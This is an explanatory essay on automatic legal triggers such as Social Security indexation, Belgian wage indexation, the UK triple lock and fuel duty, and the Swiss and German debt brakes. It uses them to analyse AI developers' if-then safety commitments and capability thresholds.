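# Automatic legal triggers and what they teach if-then AI safety commitments

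## What is an automatic legal trigger, and how do AI commitments use the same form?

An automatic legal trigger is a rule that brings about a consequence when a number reaches a set point or a date arrives, without anyone making a new decision. Legislators have long written such rules into pension, tax and budget laws. Since 2023, several developers of advanced AI models have made promises in the same form: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place.

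The older triggers are of four kinds. An indexation clause adjusts a payment, tax bracket or price in line with a published index, usually of prices or wages. A debt brake caps a government's deficit or debt and requires a correction when the government exceeds the cap. A sunset provision ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A circuit breaker temporarily halts trading on an exchange when prices move by a set percentage.

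### The parts of a trigger

The law professor David Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, divides an automatic trigger into "trigger conditions" and "trigger consequences". The condition needs an indicator (the quantity or date on which the rule depends), a threshold (the value at which the consequence is due) and someone to measure the indicator. Many triggers also have an escape clause, which suspends the rule in stated circumstances. Some also have a correction mechanism, which is a required way back to the rule after a breach or suspension. An override is a later decision, made outside the rule, that cancels or changes the consequence.

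The yearly increase in American Social Security pensions has all of these parts. Before 1975, pensions rose only when Congress voted to raise them, which it did sporadically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025). A 1972 law made the increase automatic from 1975. The indicator is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly index of the prices that urban wage earners and clerical workers pay. Each autumn the Social Security Administration compares the index's average for July to September with the highest average for those months in any earlier year. If the new average is higher, pensions rise by the percentage difference, rounded to a tenth of a percent. In 2024 the average was 308.729, up from 301.236 the year before, so pensions rose by 2.5 percent from January 2025.

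Congress has changed the threshold once, in 1986, when it lowered the price rise needed for a pension increase from at least 3 percent to anything above zero. Pensions never go down. When prices fell in 2009, pensions stayed the same and the benchmark stayed at the 2008 average of 215.495. The 2010 average of 214.136 was higher than the 2009 average but still below the benchmark, so pensions did not rise in January 2011 either. They rose again, by 3.6 percent, only after the index reached 223.233 in 2011, 3.6 percent above the 2008 level.

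The escape clause protects the trust funds that pay the pensions. Under the Social Security Administration's (1986) regulation, if the funds hold less than 20 percent of a year's spending, the increase follows prices or average wages, whichever grew less. A companion rule, the Social Security Administration's *Additional cost-of-living increase*, provides an additional increase after years in which the lower wage figure applied, once the funds recover to more than 32 percent. The clause is not close to applying, since the funds held 151 percent of a year's spending at the start of 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *Detailed Single Year Tables*. In *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, the political scientist Kent Weaver (2011) calls the clause "very weak" because it applies only when a funding crisis is already severe and changes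 little even then.

In ordinary years the rule operates automatically. The latest increase, reported in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026), adds about $75 a month to the average retirement pension and did not require a vote in Congress.

### Why legislators choose automatic rules

That last fact is rather odd, because raising pensions is popular and a legislator who votes for a rise before an election can take credit for it. Indexation gives up that chance. Yet Weaver's *Automatic Government* (1988) reports that programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget had indexation provisions by then. Weaver argues that politicians want to avoid blame even more than they want credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, a point he had made earlier in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986).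 A legislator who leaves the yearly rise to an index gets less credit but doesn't have to defend a small rise when money is short.

*Setting and Firing Policy Triggers* (Weaver, 1989) extends the argument from indexation to triggers in general. Tying policy to a statistic saves governments work and makes policy more regular, but Weaver thinks three political aims also help explain why triggers spread: reducing conflict, binding future policymakers and avoiding blame. These aims influence which trigger legislators pick, so the choice of indicator is partly political.

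The wish to reduce conflict helps explain the trigger in American unemployment insurance. Congress used to pass temporary extensions of benefits in each recession, with a new dispute and delay each time. In 1970 it created a standing programme that extends benefits in any state where unemployment passes certain levels. Kamin, who describes the case, emphasises inertia more than Weaver does. Congress can deal with only so many issues and its parties often fail to reach a deal, so laws stay the same while conditions change, unless a trigger adjusts them.

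Binding future policymakers is the most doubtful aim of a trigger. Advocates of budget rules compare them to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but Kamin objects that, unless a trigger has special procedural protection, legislators can switch it off by the same process that created it. He points to American budget controls that lost their force once a coalition formed to override them. A trigger does change the default, because people who want to stop the consequence have to pass a law, while those who want to keep it only have to block one. On this account, a trigger will stay in force when legislators would accept the adjustment but cannot agree to enact it, and will lose its force when everyone who could block a repeal wants the trigger gone.

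Weaver makes a similar point in later work on pensions. Politicians may pledge to let future cuts take effect, then be tempted to break that pledge and claim credit for preventing the cuts. A stronger safeguard, such as requiring a supermajority to stop the adjustment, is possible. But legislators must win support for it at the outset, and people who expect to lose from the adjustment will oppose it.

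Weaver's 1989 article also warns that using statistics as triggers often politicises them. Once a figure determines who gets money, people have a reason to care how statisticians calculate it. In the pension paper, Weaver adds that politicians may press statistical agencies to avoid projections that would trigger unpopular cuts. He thinks this danger is smaller where the agency is professional and independent.

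The other warning is that policy becomes harmfully rigid. The drafters chose the response in advance, and it takes effect even when circumstances have changed in ways they did not foresee. Kamin accepts this rigidity in exchange for speed and predictability. In a market for carbon permits, for example, a formula can release more permits when their price is higher than expected, but it cannot account for new research on how strongly the climate responds to emissions, because somebody has to judge what the research means.

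### Triggers that adjust policy and triggers that raise an alarm

In *In Good Times and Bad*, Kamin (2014) distinguishes triggers that adjust policy themselves from triggers meant to force an issue onto the legislature's agenda. The pension increase and the extended unemployment benefits are examples of the first kind. The second kind is for cases that need judgement. In the 2017 article, Kamin calls these triggers alarm bells and distinguishes soft alarms from loud ones.

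A soft alarm only provides information. A 2003 law requires the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to estimate whether general government revenue will pay for at least 45 percent of its costs in the current year or any of the next six. If two annual reports in a row find that it will, this triggers a warning, and the president must send Congress a proposal. The warning was in effect every year from 2007 to 2013, and Congress passed nothing in direct response. President Obama declined to send any proposals, arguing among other things that the requirement was unconstitutional.

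A loud alarm makes the law worse on purpose, so that legislators will want to replace it. An expiry date often works like this, because a programme that people rely on will lapse unless Congress acts. Congress may still fail to act, leaving the country with the bad law.

Kamin prefers automatic adjustment wherever the new information is discrete and legislators can decide on the right response beforehand. Automatic adjustment is harder to draft than an alarm bell, because legislators must find a metric and also agree on the response to it, which an alarm bell lets them decide later.

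### If-then commitments

AI developers call their version of the trigger an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these commitments "conditional protocols" that set off specific responses when models reach predefined capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the commitment applies. Developers publish the thresholds, along with their tests and safeguards, in documents called frontier safety frameworks.

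The idea of if-then commitments for AI took shape in 2023. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) recounts working that year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define "responsible scaling policies" and argue for them publicly. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic.) Companies published the first such policies in late 2023. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had relatively detailed ones.

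In connection with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how they would stay within them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies would choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that there was still no universally accepted set of thresholds.

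Much of the appeal of an if-then commitment is that, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes, it fixes who acts and how without a prediction of when. Karnofsky sees a political advantage in this, because people who disagree about timing can support the same commitment. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon think it will bring in safeguards soon, and those who expect them late or never think it will require little beyond some testing. This is Weaver's first motive, reducing conflict, applied to AI.

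Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail, about a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The indicator is how much the model helps a malicious person who has, say, a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The threshold is reached when that person would have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

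At that point, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that cannot do these things should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

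Measurement is much harder here than with pensions. The ideal experiment would test whether novices could build and release a weapon with the model's help, but that is out of the question. Developers mostly give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. If it does badly on those, it probably could not replace an expert. Karnofsky proposes leaving a margin, so that the safeguards are required when tests suggest the capability is near.

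A developer might also include an escape clause that lets it stop complying if a rival that does not follow such rules is close to building more capable models. Karnofsky's sample wording for this clause does not state what would bring the developer back into compliance, so it has no counterpart to the 32 percent rule in Social Security.

Only some companies' frameworks are adjusting triggers in Kamin's sense. OpenAI and Anthropic tied specific safeguards to levels of capability. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed possible safeguards but left the company to choose among them case by case, which is closer to an alarm bell. Anthropic also left safeguards undecided for capabilities it did not yet understand well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic defers both the thresholds and the safeguards to "a future iteration of this policy".

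That phrase also shows how a company's promise differs from a legal duty. For Social Security, Congress wrote the rule, the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures prices, and a third body pays the pensions. Under a voluntary framework, one company can set the threshold, run the test, judge the result and apply the safeguards. It can also amend the framework by publishing a new version, as Anthropic has since done. Some companies have told their boards or outside auditors to review these decisions. This helps, but the company still decides how much the reviewers see and what happens next.

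When each company writes its own rule, similar capabilities can also trigger different responses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 as "High" under its own framework, so it added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on one of the same hacking tests, completing it in six out of ten attempts, compared with two out of ten for GPT-5.5. However, no protocol in Anthropic's scaling policy applied, because the policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities.

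Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He sees the commitments as a way to try out rules that regulators could later enforce. Some thresholds are already law. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A legislature can repeal such a threshold, just as Congress can repeal the pension increase, but a developer cannot repeal it alone.

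## Do indexation clauses keep working when they become expensive?

Indexation clauses cost governments and employers most when prices rise fast. Legislators who accepted a clause when inflation was low then have a reason to weaken it. Some clauses have stayed in force for decades despite this pressure, but governments have cancelled or rewritten others.

### How a formula turns an index into a payment

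The basic formula changes a payment by the same percentage as the index. If a pension is $1,000 a month and the index goes from 200 to 208, the pension rises by 4 percent, to $1,040. The next increase starts from $1,040, so if the index rises another 3 percent, the pension reaches $1,071.20. If the government had skipped the first increase, the pension would be only $1,030. Skipping one increase therefore lowers every later payment, unless the government eventually makes up the difference.

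In Belgium, some sectors raise pay on a fixed date each year, according to DLA Piper's *Belgium approves temporary exemption to automatic indexation of remuneration*. Others, such as the chemical industry, raise it by 2 percent each time the price index has risen by 2 percent, so high inflation makes increases more frequent rather than bigger.

A formula can also pass on only part of a price rise. *Automatic Cost of Living Adjustments* (Cashell, 2010) describes such a rule in one of the pension schemes for US federal employees. Retirees get the full increase when prices rise up to 2 percent, and 2 percent when prices rise between 2 and 3 percent. When prices rise more than 3 percent, they get one percentage point less than inflation.

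### The American error of 1972

The 1972 law that made Social Security increases automatic mistakenly counted inflation twice for people still at work. A new pension was a percentage of the worker's average past wage, and the law raised that percentage in line with prices. But inflation also pushed up wages, so it raised both the percentage and the average it applied to. The formula worked for people who had already retired, because their past wages no longer changed.

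Suppose the percentage is 40 and the average wage is $500, which gives a pension of $200. Prices and wages then both rise by 10 percent. The percentage becomes 44, and someone already retired gets $220, as intended. Someone who retires later, once their average wage has reached $550, gets 44 percent of that, or $242. That is 21 percent more than the original $200, although prices rose by only 10 percent.

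The error would have stayed small with low inflation and steady wage growth. The inflation of the 1970s made it large, and pensions for new retirees rose faster than the wages they replaced. The excess increases happened automatically, and Congress had to pass a new law to stop them. The 1977 law separated the two calculations. The formula now adjusts a worker's past earnings for the growth of average wages, and price indexation begins only when the worker reaches 62.

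When Congress repaired the formula, it applied the new one to people born in 1917 or later and left older people on the more generous old one. Some of those born just after the cut-off received smaller pensions than slightly older people with similar earnings, and they campaigned unsuccessfully for compensation into the 1990s.

### The American increase has held

Since then, Social Security pensions have risen whenever the index required it, with one delay. In 1983, when the pension fund was close to running out, Congress moved that year's increase from July to the following January and made the later date permanent.

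Congress let the expensive increases through, including one of 14.3 percent in 1980. Pensions went up by 5.9 percent for 2022 and 8.7 percent for 2023, according to International Business Times UK's *Social Security 2026 COLA of 2.8% to Boost Average Monthly Income*. A government shutdown in October 2025 delayed the announcement of the 2026 increase by nine days, as Money's *2026 Social Security COLA* reported, but pensions still rose in January.

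The clause came under a different kind of pressure in 2010, 2011 and 2016, when it produced no increase. In January 2010, Cashell cited an official projection that the next increase would not come until 2013, but it came in 2012. President Obama asked Congress for a one-off $250 payment to make up for the missing increase, and Congress did not pass it. Pensioners had not lost purchasing power in 2010, since prices had fallen.

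Cashell suggests that indexed programmes are hard to change because people come to treat the indexed amount as a guarantee of future benefits. Indexed benefits keep rising even when the economy is weak and tax revenue is lower than expected, so legislators come under pressure to save on the programmes they set year by year.

### Which index is the right one?

Politicians who wanted smaller increases could also try to change the index. In 1996 a commission set up by the Senate Finance Committee and led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. If so, pensions and income-tax brackets were rising faster than the cost of living, and the rise in brackets was reducing tax revenue.

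The overstatement arises partly because people change what they buy when prices change. In *Indexing, Unchained* (2020), the law professor Daniel Hemel shows how much this can matter with an imaginary shopper, who first buys twelve apples at 50 cents each and four bananas at a dollar each. The two prices then swap, and the shopper buys five apples and ten bananas. Each basket costs $10 at the time of purchase.

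The first basket would now cost $14, so an index based on it shows inflation of 40 percent. The second basket would have cost $12.50 at the old prices, so an index based on it shows prices falling by 20 percent. A "chained" index uses the shopper's spending in both periods and shows a rise of about 7 percent.

Actual differences are much smaller. Cashell reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' chained index, which has data from the end of 1999, rose on average 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the standard index. Over 20 years, that would make an indexed pension 6 to 8 percent lower. The Bureau improved its standard index after 1996, but a decade later Robert Gordon, a member of the Boskin Commission, still estimated that it overstated inflation by 0.8 percentage points a year.

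A deficit commission in 2010 and the Obama administration in 2013 proposed using the chained index for Social Security, arguing that it was more accurate. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, replied that it was less accurate for pensioners. An experimental index for older consumers, which gives more weight to medical care, supports the idea that their costs differ. It rose by 3.1 percent a year from 1982 to 2011, compared with 2.9 percent for the standard indexes.

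Congress adopted the chained index for tax brackets in 2017 but has never adopted it for Social Security. Few taxpayers notice when a bracket rises slightly less than it would have. Pensioners would be more likely to notice a smaller increase, because the Social Security Administration sends them a notice of their new benefit amount every year.

Hemel thinks the choice of index depends on values rather than accuracy, because each index correctly measures what it is designed to measure. Legislators who want pensioners to share in economic growth, for instance, could choose an index of national income. Hemel is right that the main choice is about values, but accuracy still matters once legislators have decided to protect pensioners' standard of living, because some indexes will do that better than others. The American dispute was at least about methods that anyone could examine, whereas Argentina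 falsified its price index.

### Belgium has changed its formula several times

Belgium indexes most private wages as well as pensions and benefits, so high inflation quickly raises employers' costs. Its governments have kept the system but repeatedly reduced what it pays out. In 1994 the government switched to a "health index", which leaves out tobacco, alcohol, petrol and diesel, so a jump in petrol prices no longer raised wages directly.

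In 2015 the Belgian government skipped a 2 percent wage increase by multiplying the index in the formula, a four-month average, by 0.98. Prices then had to rise by roughly another 2 percent before the next increase, and wages remained lower than they would otherwise have been. Apart from this, indexation continued, and in January 2026 it raised pay by 2.19 percent for more than half a million workers in one large group of employers, according to The Brussels Times' *Lower Belgian private sector pay rises expected for 2026*.

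In late May 2026 Belgium's parliament approved a cap on indexation. Increases apply in full only to the first €4,000 of monthly pay, or the first €2,000 of a pension or benefit, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves controversial wage index reform and pension changes*. The cap applies twice, from June 2026 and again from 2028.

The cap applies only to the first 2 percent of indexation each time. DLA Piper's *Belgium introduces major reforms to automatic wage indexation* gives the example of someone who earns €10,000 a month when indexation is 2.2 percent. They receive 2 percent of €4,000 (€80) plus 0.2 percent of their whole salary (€20), instead of the €220 they would have received under full indexation. Someone on €5,000 loses only about €20 a month, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium caps automatic wage indexation*.

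Employers' federations joined the unions in asking for a delay to the cap, even though it would mean smaller pay rises, according to The Brussels Times' *Employers and trade unions ask De Wever to postpone vote*. The two sides had also agreed on an alternative, smoothing out energy prices in the index. Deloitte Legal's *The new cents index and wage moderation* explains that the government refused because the cap brings in money at once. The original plan included a new contribution from employers to replace the tax and social security revenue lost on the smaller pay rises. The Brussels Times' *Christian trade union says budget agreement lacks compassion* reported that the union called the cap a double "index jump" and claimed that nearly half of employees would feel the strain.

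### Britain suspended its pension link for one year

Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, price growth or 2.5 percent, a policy known as the triple lock. Only the earnings part is a standing legal duty.

Taking the highest figure every year makes pensions grow faster than either index over time. Suppose prices rise by 5 percent and earnings by 1 percent in one year, and the figures are reversed the next year. Over the two years, prices and earnings each rise by about 6 percent, but the pension rises by just over 10 percent.

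Earnings fell in 2020 during the pandemic, and under the existing law pensions could not have risen. Parliament changed the law to allow an increase, as FE News' *Pension boost protected by new bill* describes, and pensions rose by 2.5 percent. By the next year workers had returned to full pay, and earnings appeared to have grown by about 8 percent. Raising pensions by that much would have cost around £5 billion a year, according to CIPP's *MPs stand firm on the state pension triple lock* (2021).

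The government proposed to use prices instead of earnings for one year. The House of Lords wanted to keep the earnings link but allow "reasonable adjustments" to the earnings figure for the effects of the pandemic (UK Parliament, *Social Security (Up-rating of Benefits) Bill*, 2021). The Commons rejected this by 300 votes to 229, and pensions rose by 3.1 percent in April 2022. Because the resulting law covered a single tax year, the earnings link came back without another vote. In April 2023 the government raised pensions by 10.1 percent, in line with prices.

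The state pension is still being uprated by its indexation rule. In *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*, the work and pensions secretary, McFadden (2026), announced that the pension will rise by 3.9 percent in April 2027, in line with earnings. Most other benefits in the review will rise by 3.5 percent, in line with prices.

A larger change is due in April 2030. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that pensions would from then on rise each year by at least prices or 2.5 percent and keep their value relative to earnings "over time", but would no longer have to match earnings growth every year. *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030* (Self, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, that puts the yearly cost of the existing lock, if it lasted until 2050, at between £5 billion and £40 billion. The range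 is wide partly because the cost depends on how often prices and earnings swap places as the faster-rising measure. The institute's director, Miller, calls the change "major and welcome" in *How will the new triple lock work*. A union leader had warned that scrapping the lock would be "electoral suicide", and Burnham put the change off until after the next general election is due.

### Britain has cancelled its fuel duty rises since 2011

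On the day McFadden announced the pension rise, the chancellor, John Healey, froze fuel duty again. *Budget 2026* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the tax on petrol and diesel will stay at about 53p a litre until July 2027, and counts this as the 15th consecutive year of the freeze. Throughout the freeze, the official policy has been that the duty rises with inflation.

Fuel duty indexation is, strictly speaking, a repeated promise to legislate rather than an automatic trigger, so it has never had the legal force of the American pension increase. The Treasury Committee's *Fuel Duty* (2023), a report by MPs, points out that the inflation-linked rise has no basis in statute and that any change in the rate requires legislation. If Parliament does nothing, the duty stays the same and inflation reduces its real value.

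Fuel duty last rose in cash terms on 1 January 2011. *Fuel duties*, a guide by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster, lists the decisions since then. Chancellors at first delayed rises by a few months, then cancelled them outright, and in 2022 cut the duty by 5p, a cut meant to last 12 months. In November 2025 the government scheduled that cut to end in three steps from September 2026, but then extended it.

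By the end of the 2010–15 parliament, the UK fuel duty rate was already around 20 percent below the path the OBR had originally assumed (OBR, *The indexation of excise and environmental duties in our forecast*). The OBR puts the total cost of the freezes up to 2026–27 at £120 billion, as quoted in Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025*.

The OBR has to base its forecasts on stated government policy, so it keeps counting revenue from fuel duty rises that never happen. Its November 2022 forecast included a 23 percent increase, worth £5.7 billion in the following year. PoliticsHome reported that Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, called this an assumption made by the OBR and "not government policy". Paul Johnson, then director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, had earlier said that an inflation-linked rise was very unlikely.

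The Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury assume no rise. The Treasury kept assuming one, and in November 2025 the OBR warned that revenue would be £3.6 billion a year lower from 2027–28 if the rate stayed flat. This arrangement suits chancellors, who can count the future revenue in each forecast and cancel the rise when it gets close.

### Italy ended its clause and Sweden softened its own

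Italy's wage indexation, the *scala mobile* or "escalator", was much more firmly established than British fuel duty policy. Under a 1975 agreement between employers and unions, each one-point rise in the price index came to add the same sum in lire to every worker's pay. That sum was a larger percentage of a low wage than of a high one, so pay differences narrowed when inflation was high. Inflation passed 20 percent in 1980, and critics argued that indexation was adding to it, because firms raised prices to cover the higher wages.

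In February 1984 the Italian government of Bettino Craxi limited that year's indexation payments by decree. The Communist Party forced a referendum on the decree, and in June 1985 about 54 percent of voters chose to keep the cut. The government, employers and unions agreed to end the indexation system in July 1992, when Italy's public finances and currency were under heavy pressure.

Sweden's pension formula became hard to apply when it required a cut. Pensions there normally change each year by the growth in average incomes minus 1.6 percentage points. A 2001 law added a balancing rule. Each year the authorities divide the pension system's assets, including the estimated value of future contributions, by the pensions it owes. If the result is below 1, pensions grow more slowly or fall until the system is back in balance.

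The 2008 financial crisis reduced the value of the system's reserve funds and brought the ratio down to 0.9672. Before the first cut took effect, parliament changed the calculation to use a three-year average of the funds' value, which raised the ratio to 0.9826. Pensions fell by 3 percent in 2010 instead of about 4.5 percent, and the government also reduced pensioners' taxes. But the averaging only spread the loss out, and pensions fell by another 4.3 percent in 2011. As the finances improved, the rule allowed pensions to grow faster than usual until they returned to their normal path in 2018.

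### Do clauses survive because voters gain from them?

The obvious explanation for these differences is that indexation survives when many voters gain from it and fails when its costs are concentrated or visible. The American pension increase fits well, since tens of millions of people receive it and all workers and employers share the cost. British benefits also fit, since the statement that raised pensions by 3.9 percent also froze the rates that limit housing support for private renters, a smaller group with less political weight.

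Fuel duty supports only half of the explanation. Its cost is spread over millions of drivers, so concentrated costs cannot be the reason for the freeze. Visibility is a more plausible reason. ConservativeHome's *Fuel duty looks set to become a 4 billion black hole* (2024) argues that people notice a rise in fuel duty, but not the "relatively stealthy" revenue from fiscal drag, the extra tax people pay when their incomes rise and tax thresholds do not.

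Fiscal drag is a problem for the theory. British law raises the tax-free personal allowance with prices unless Parliament decides otherwise. Nearly every taxpayer gains from this, but Parliament froze the allowance at £12,570 from 2021. The number of people who gain seems to matter less than whether they would notice losing the increase, which is also why Congress could adopt the chained index more easily for taxes than for pensions. This is close to Weaver's account of politicians avoiding blame.

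Italy is harder to explain this way. Workers could see what indexation added to their pay, and a majority of voters still upheld the cut, perhaps because they had come to blame the clause for inflation. Swedish pensioners could see their losses just as clearly, and the cut went ahead in a milder form. Sweden's main parties had designed the pension system together, so none could easily blame the others for it.

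The legal default also matters, though these cases do not show how much. If legislators do nothing, American pensions rise but British fuel duty stays the same. But fuel duty rises are unpopular, so the freeze might well have happened even if the law had made them automatic. The frozen personal allowance suggests that a default gives limited protection in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually change the law within months. To change the law, an American president needs both houses of Congress, and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

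Expense alone does not explain when governments intervened. Britain refused to pay an 8 percent pension rise in 2022 but paid 10.1 percent a year later. Ministers could describe the earnings figure behind the 8 percent rise as a side effect of the pandemic, and pensioners had not suffered a matching loss. The 10.1 percent figure reflected prices that pensioners were already paying.

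## Do debt brakes hold when governments want to borrow?

A debt brake restrains the government that has to apply it, whereas an indexation clause mostly pays money to other people. When ministers want to spend more than the limit allows, they can cut something else, raise taxes, use an escape clause or change the rule. Switzerland has kept its brake since 2003, though it has given itself extra time to make up for its pandemic spending. Germany suspended its limit for four years in a row, and in 2025 it amended its constitution to allow far more borrowing.

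### The Swiss rule limits spending

Swiss voters approved their debt brake in December 2001, with about 85 percent in favor. It caps federal spending each year at expected revenue multiplied by the ratio of trend GDP to actual GDP. Trend GDP is an estimate of what the economy would produce in a normal year.

Suppose the government expects revenue of 80 billion francs. Trend GDP is 800 billion, but a recession has reduced actual GDP to 784 billion. Multiplying revenue by 800/784, or about 1.02, gives a spending ceiling of about 81.6 billion, so the government may run a deficit of about 1.6 billion. If GDP is instead 816 billion and revenue has grown in proportion, the ceiling is still about 81.6 billion, and the government must run a surplus of about the same size. Spending stays steady, and deficits in bad years and surpluses in good years should roughly cancel out.

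The ceiling is based on forecasts, so it can turn out to be wrong. After the year ends, officials recalculate it from actual figures and record any difference between the corrected ceiling and actual spending in a compensation account. If revenue in the recession example came to 79 billion instead of 80 billion, the corrected ceiling would be 80.6 billion. A government that had spent 81.6 billion would have a shortfall of 1 billion in the account, which it must make up by spending less than the ceiling in later years. If the total shortfall exceeds 6 percent of the previous year's spending, the government has three years to remove the excess.

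In an emergency, parliament can raise the ceiling if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees. Originally, the government did not have to offset this extra spending. Since 2010, it has had to record the spending in a second account, the amortisation account, and normally offset it from the ordinary budget within six years.

### The German rule limits borrowing

Germany wrote its debt brake into the constitution in 2009, after the financial crisis. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* sets out how it works. The federal budget should balance without borrowing, and it counts as balanced if borrowing is no more than 0.35 percent of GDP. A cyclical component raises the limit in a downturn and lowers it in an upswing.

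With a GDP of €4,000 billion, the basic limit is €14 billion. If the economy is 1 percent below its normal level, output is €40 billion short. The federal budget loses roughly a fifth of any shortfall through lower taxes and higher spending on the unemployed, so the government may borrow another €8 billion, or €22 billion in all. In an equally strong upswing it may borrow only €6 billion. As in Switzerland, the limit depends on an estimate of normal GDP, which leaves some room for optimistic forecasts.

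The escape clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are beyond the government's control and substantially harm the state's finances. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, must vote to use it and adopt a repayment plan at the same time. The constitution requires repayment within an "appropriate" period without setting its length, whereas Swiss law sets six years.

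### The court stopped Germany from saving up emergency borrowing

For several years the German limit was easy to meet because tax revenue was growing and interest rates were very low. The original federal budget for 2020 planned no net borrowing. On 25 March 2020 the Bundestag declared an emergency for the first time, and it went on to authorise about €218 billion of borrowing for that year. For 2021 it authorised €180 billion, then added €60 billion in June.

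The government did not need the extra €60 billion for the pandemic. A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats took office in December 2021 and wanted to spend more on climate policy without raising taxes. In January 2022 the Bundestag changed the 2021 budget retroactively and moved the €60 billion of borrowing rights into a climate fund, which grew from about €43 billion to €103 billion. The fund could use those rights in later years, when the normal limit was due to apply again.

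The coalition argued that this would help the economy recover from the pandemic. The purposes it listed included energy-efficient buildings, carbon-neutral transport and an end to a surcharge on electricity bills. A group of 197 opposition members challenged the law, as any quarter of the Bundestag's members may do.

In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void. The judges held that an emergency must actually cause the extra borrowing. Parliament has wide discretion in judging whether it does, but must give its reasons, and the judges found the reasons for this transfer insufficient. They also held that parliament must authorise emergency borrowing year by year and use it in the year it was authorised for, even if the money is put in a special fund. Parliament also had to pass a supplementary budget before the end of the year it applied to, and it passed this one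 almost a month late.

The judgment made the escape clause much harder to use as a reserve for ordinary policy. But weeks later the Bundestag used the clause again, declaring an emergency for 2023 after most of the year's spending had taken place. The declaration covered energy subsidies that the ruling had also put in doubt. The government then had to find savings for 2024. Disagreement over whether to suspend the limit again helped break up the coalition in November 2024.

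### Germany changed the rule in 2025

Friedrich Merz, whose Christian Democrats had brought the court case, promised before the February 2025 election not to undermine the debt brake. Weeks after winning, he backed an amendment that undermined it, as Martinez reports for Reuters in *Germany's Merz cools hopes for another debt brake reform*. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. The parties in favour would not have had that majority in the new Bundestag, so the outgoing Bundestag voted on the amendment in March, before the new one met.

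In *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, the economist Dullien (2026) summarises the changes. Defence spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit. If Germany spends 3 percent of GDP on defence, for example, it can borrow two-thirds of that amount without any cap. A separate fund may borrow up to €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate protection. The states, which previously could not run structural deficits, may now borrow up to 0.35 percent of GDP between them. According to Dullien, only the cyclical adjustment and the emergency loans remain from the old brake.

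The amendment overrode the debt brake rather than using its emergency clause. That clause requires a repayment plan, but the defence exemption has neither a plan nor an end date, though the fund does have a maximum size. Supporters of the change had a strong argument, since Russia was at war with Ukraine and American support for Europe had become less certain. A government that expects to spend more on defence for decades cannot easily describe each year as an unusual emergency. But that is a reason to set a new limit, and the amendment did not set one for defence.

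The Bundesbank's monthly report *Public finances* (2026) finds that the new loans also close gaps in the ordinary budget. The central bank expects the deficit to rise from 2.8 percent of GDP in 2025 to around 5 percent in 2028, and debt to rise from 63.5 to roughly 70 percent. It accepts that some extra borrowing is reasonable for now because Germany's debt is still fairly low by international standards, but calculates that debt will eventually exceed 100 percent of GDP if deficits stay above 4 percent permanently. The federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, is more critical. Its *Analyse zur Lage der Bundesfinanzen für die Beratungen zum Bundeshaushalt 2026* attributes the new debt to a weakened rule and the new fund, and criticizes the government for taking no substantial steps to bring the budget back under control.

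The coalition appointed a commission to propose a lasting reform, which was originally meant to pass by the end of 2025, but the commission didn't start work until that September. By April 2026 its members were meeting only as a formality, according to a newspaper report cited in Reuters' *Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance* (2026). In July, n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that the finance minister would receive three separate proposals. A week later Merz all but ruled out another amendment before the next election, saying that the hurdles were "extremely high" and that the coalition was divided. The commission's report was still not available in August.

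Before 2025, the two-thirds requirement protected the debt limit, and governments that could not amend the limit looked for ways around it. Now the requirement protects the exemptions as well. This fits Kamin's point that a rule survives when its opponents cannot agree on a replacement, but Germany's surviving rule is much looser than the one Merz defended to voters.

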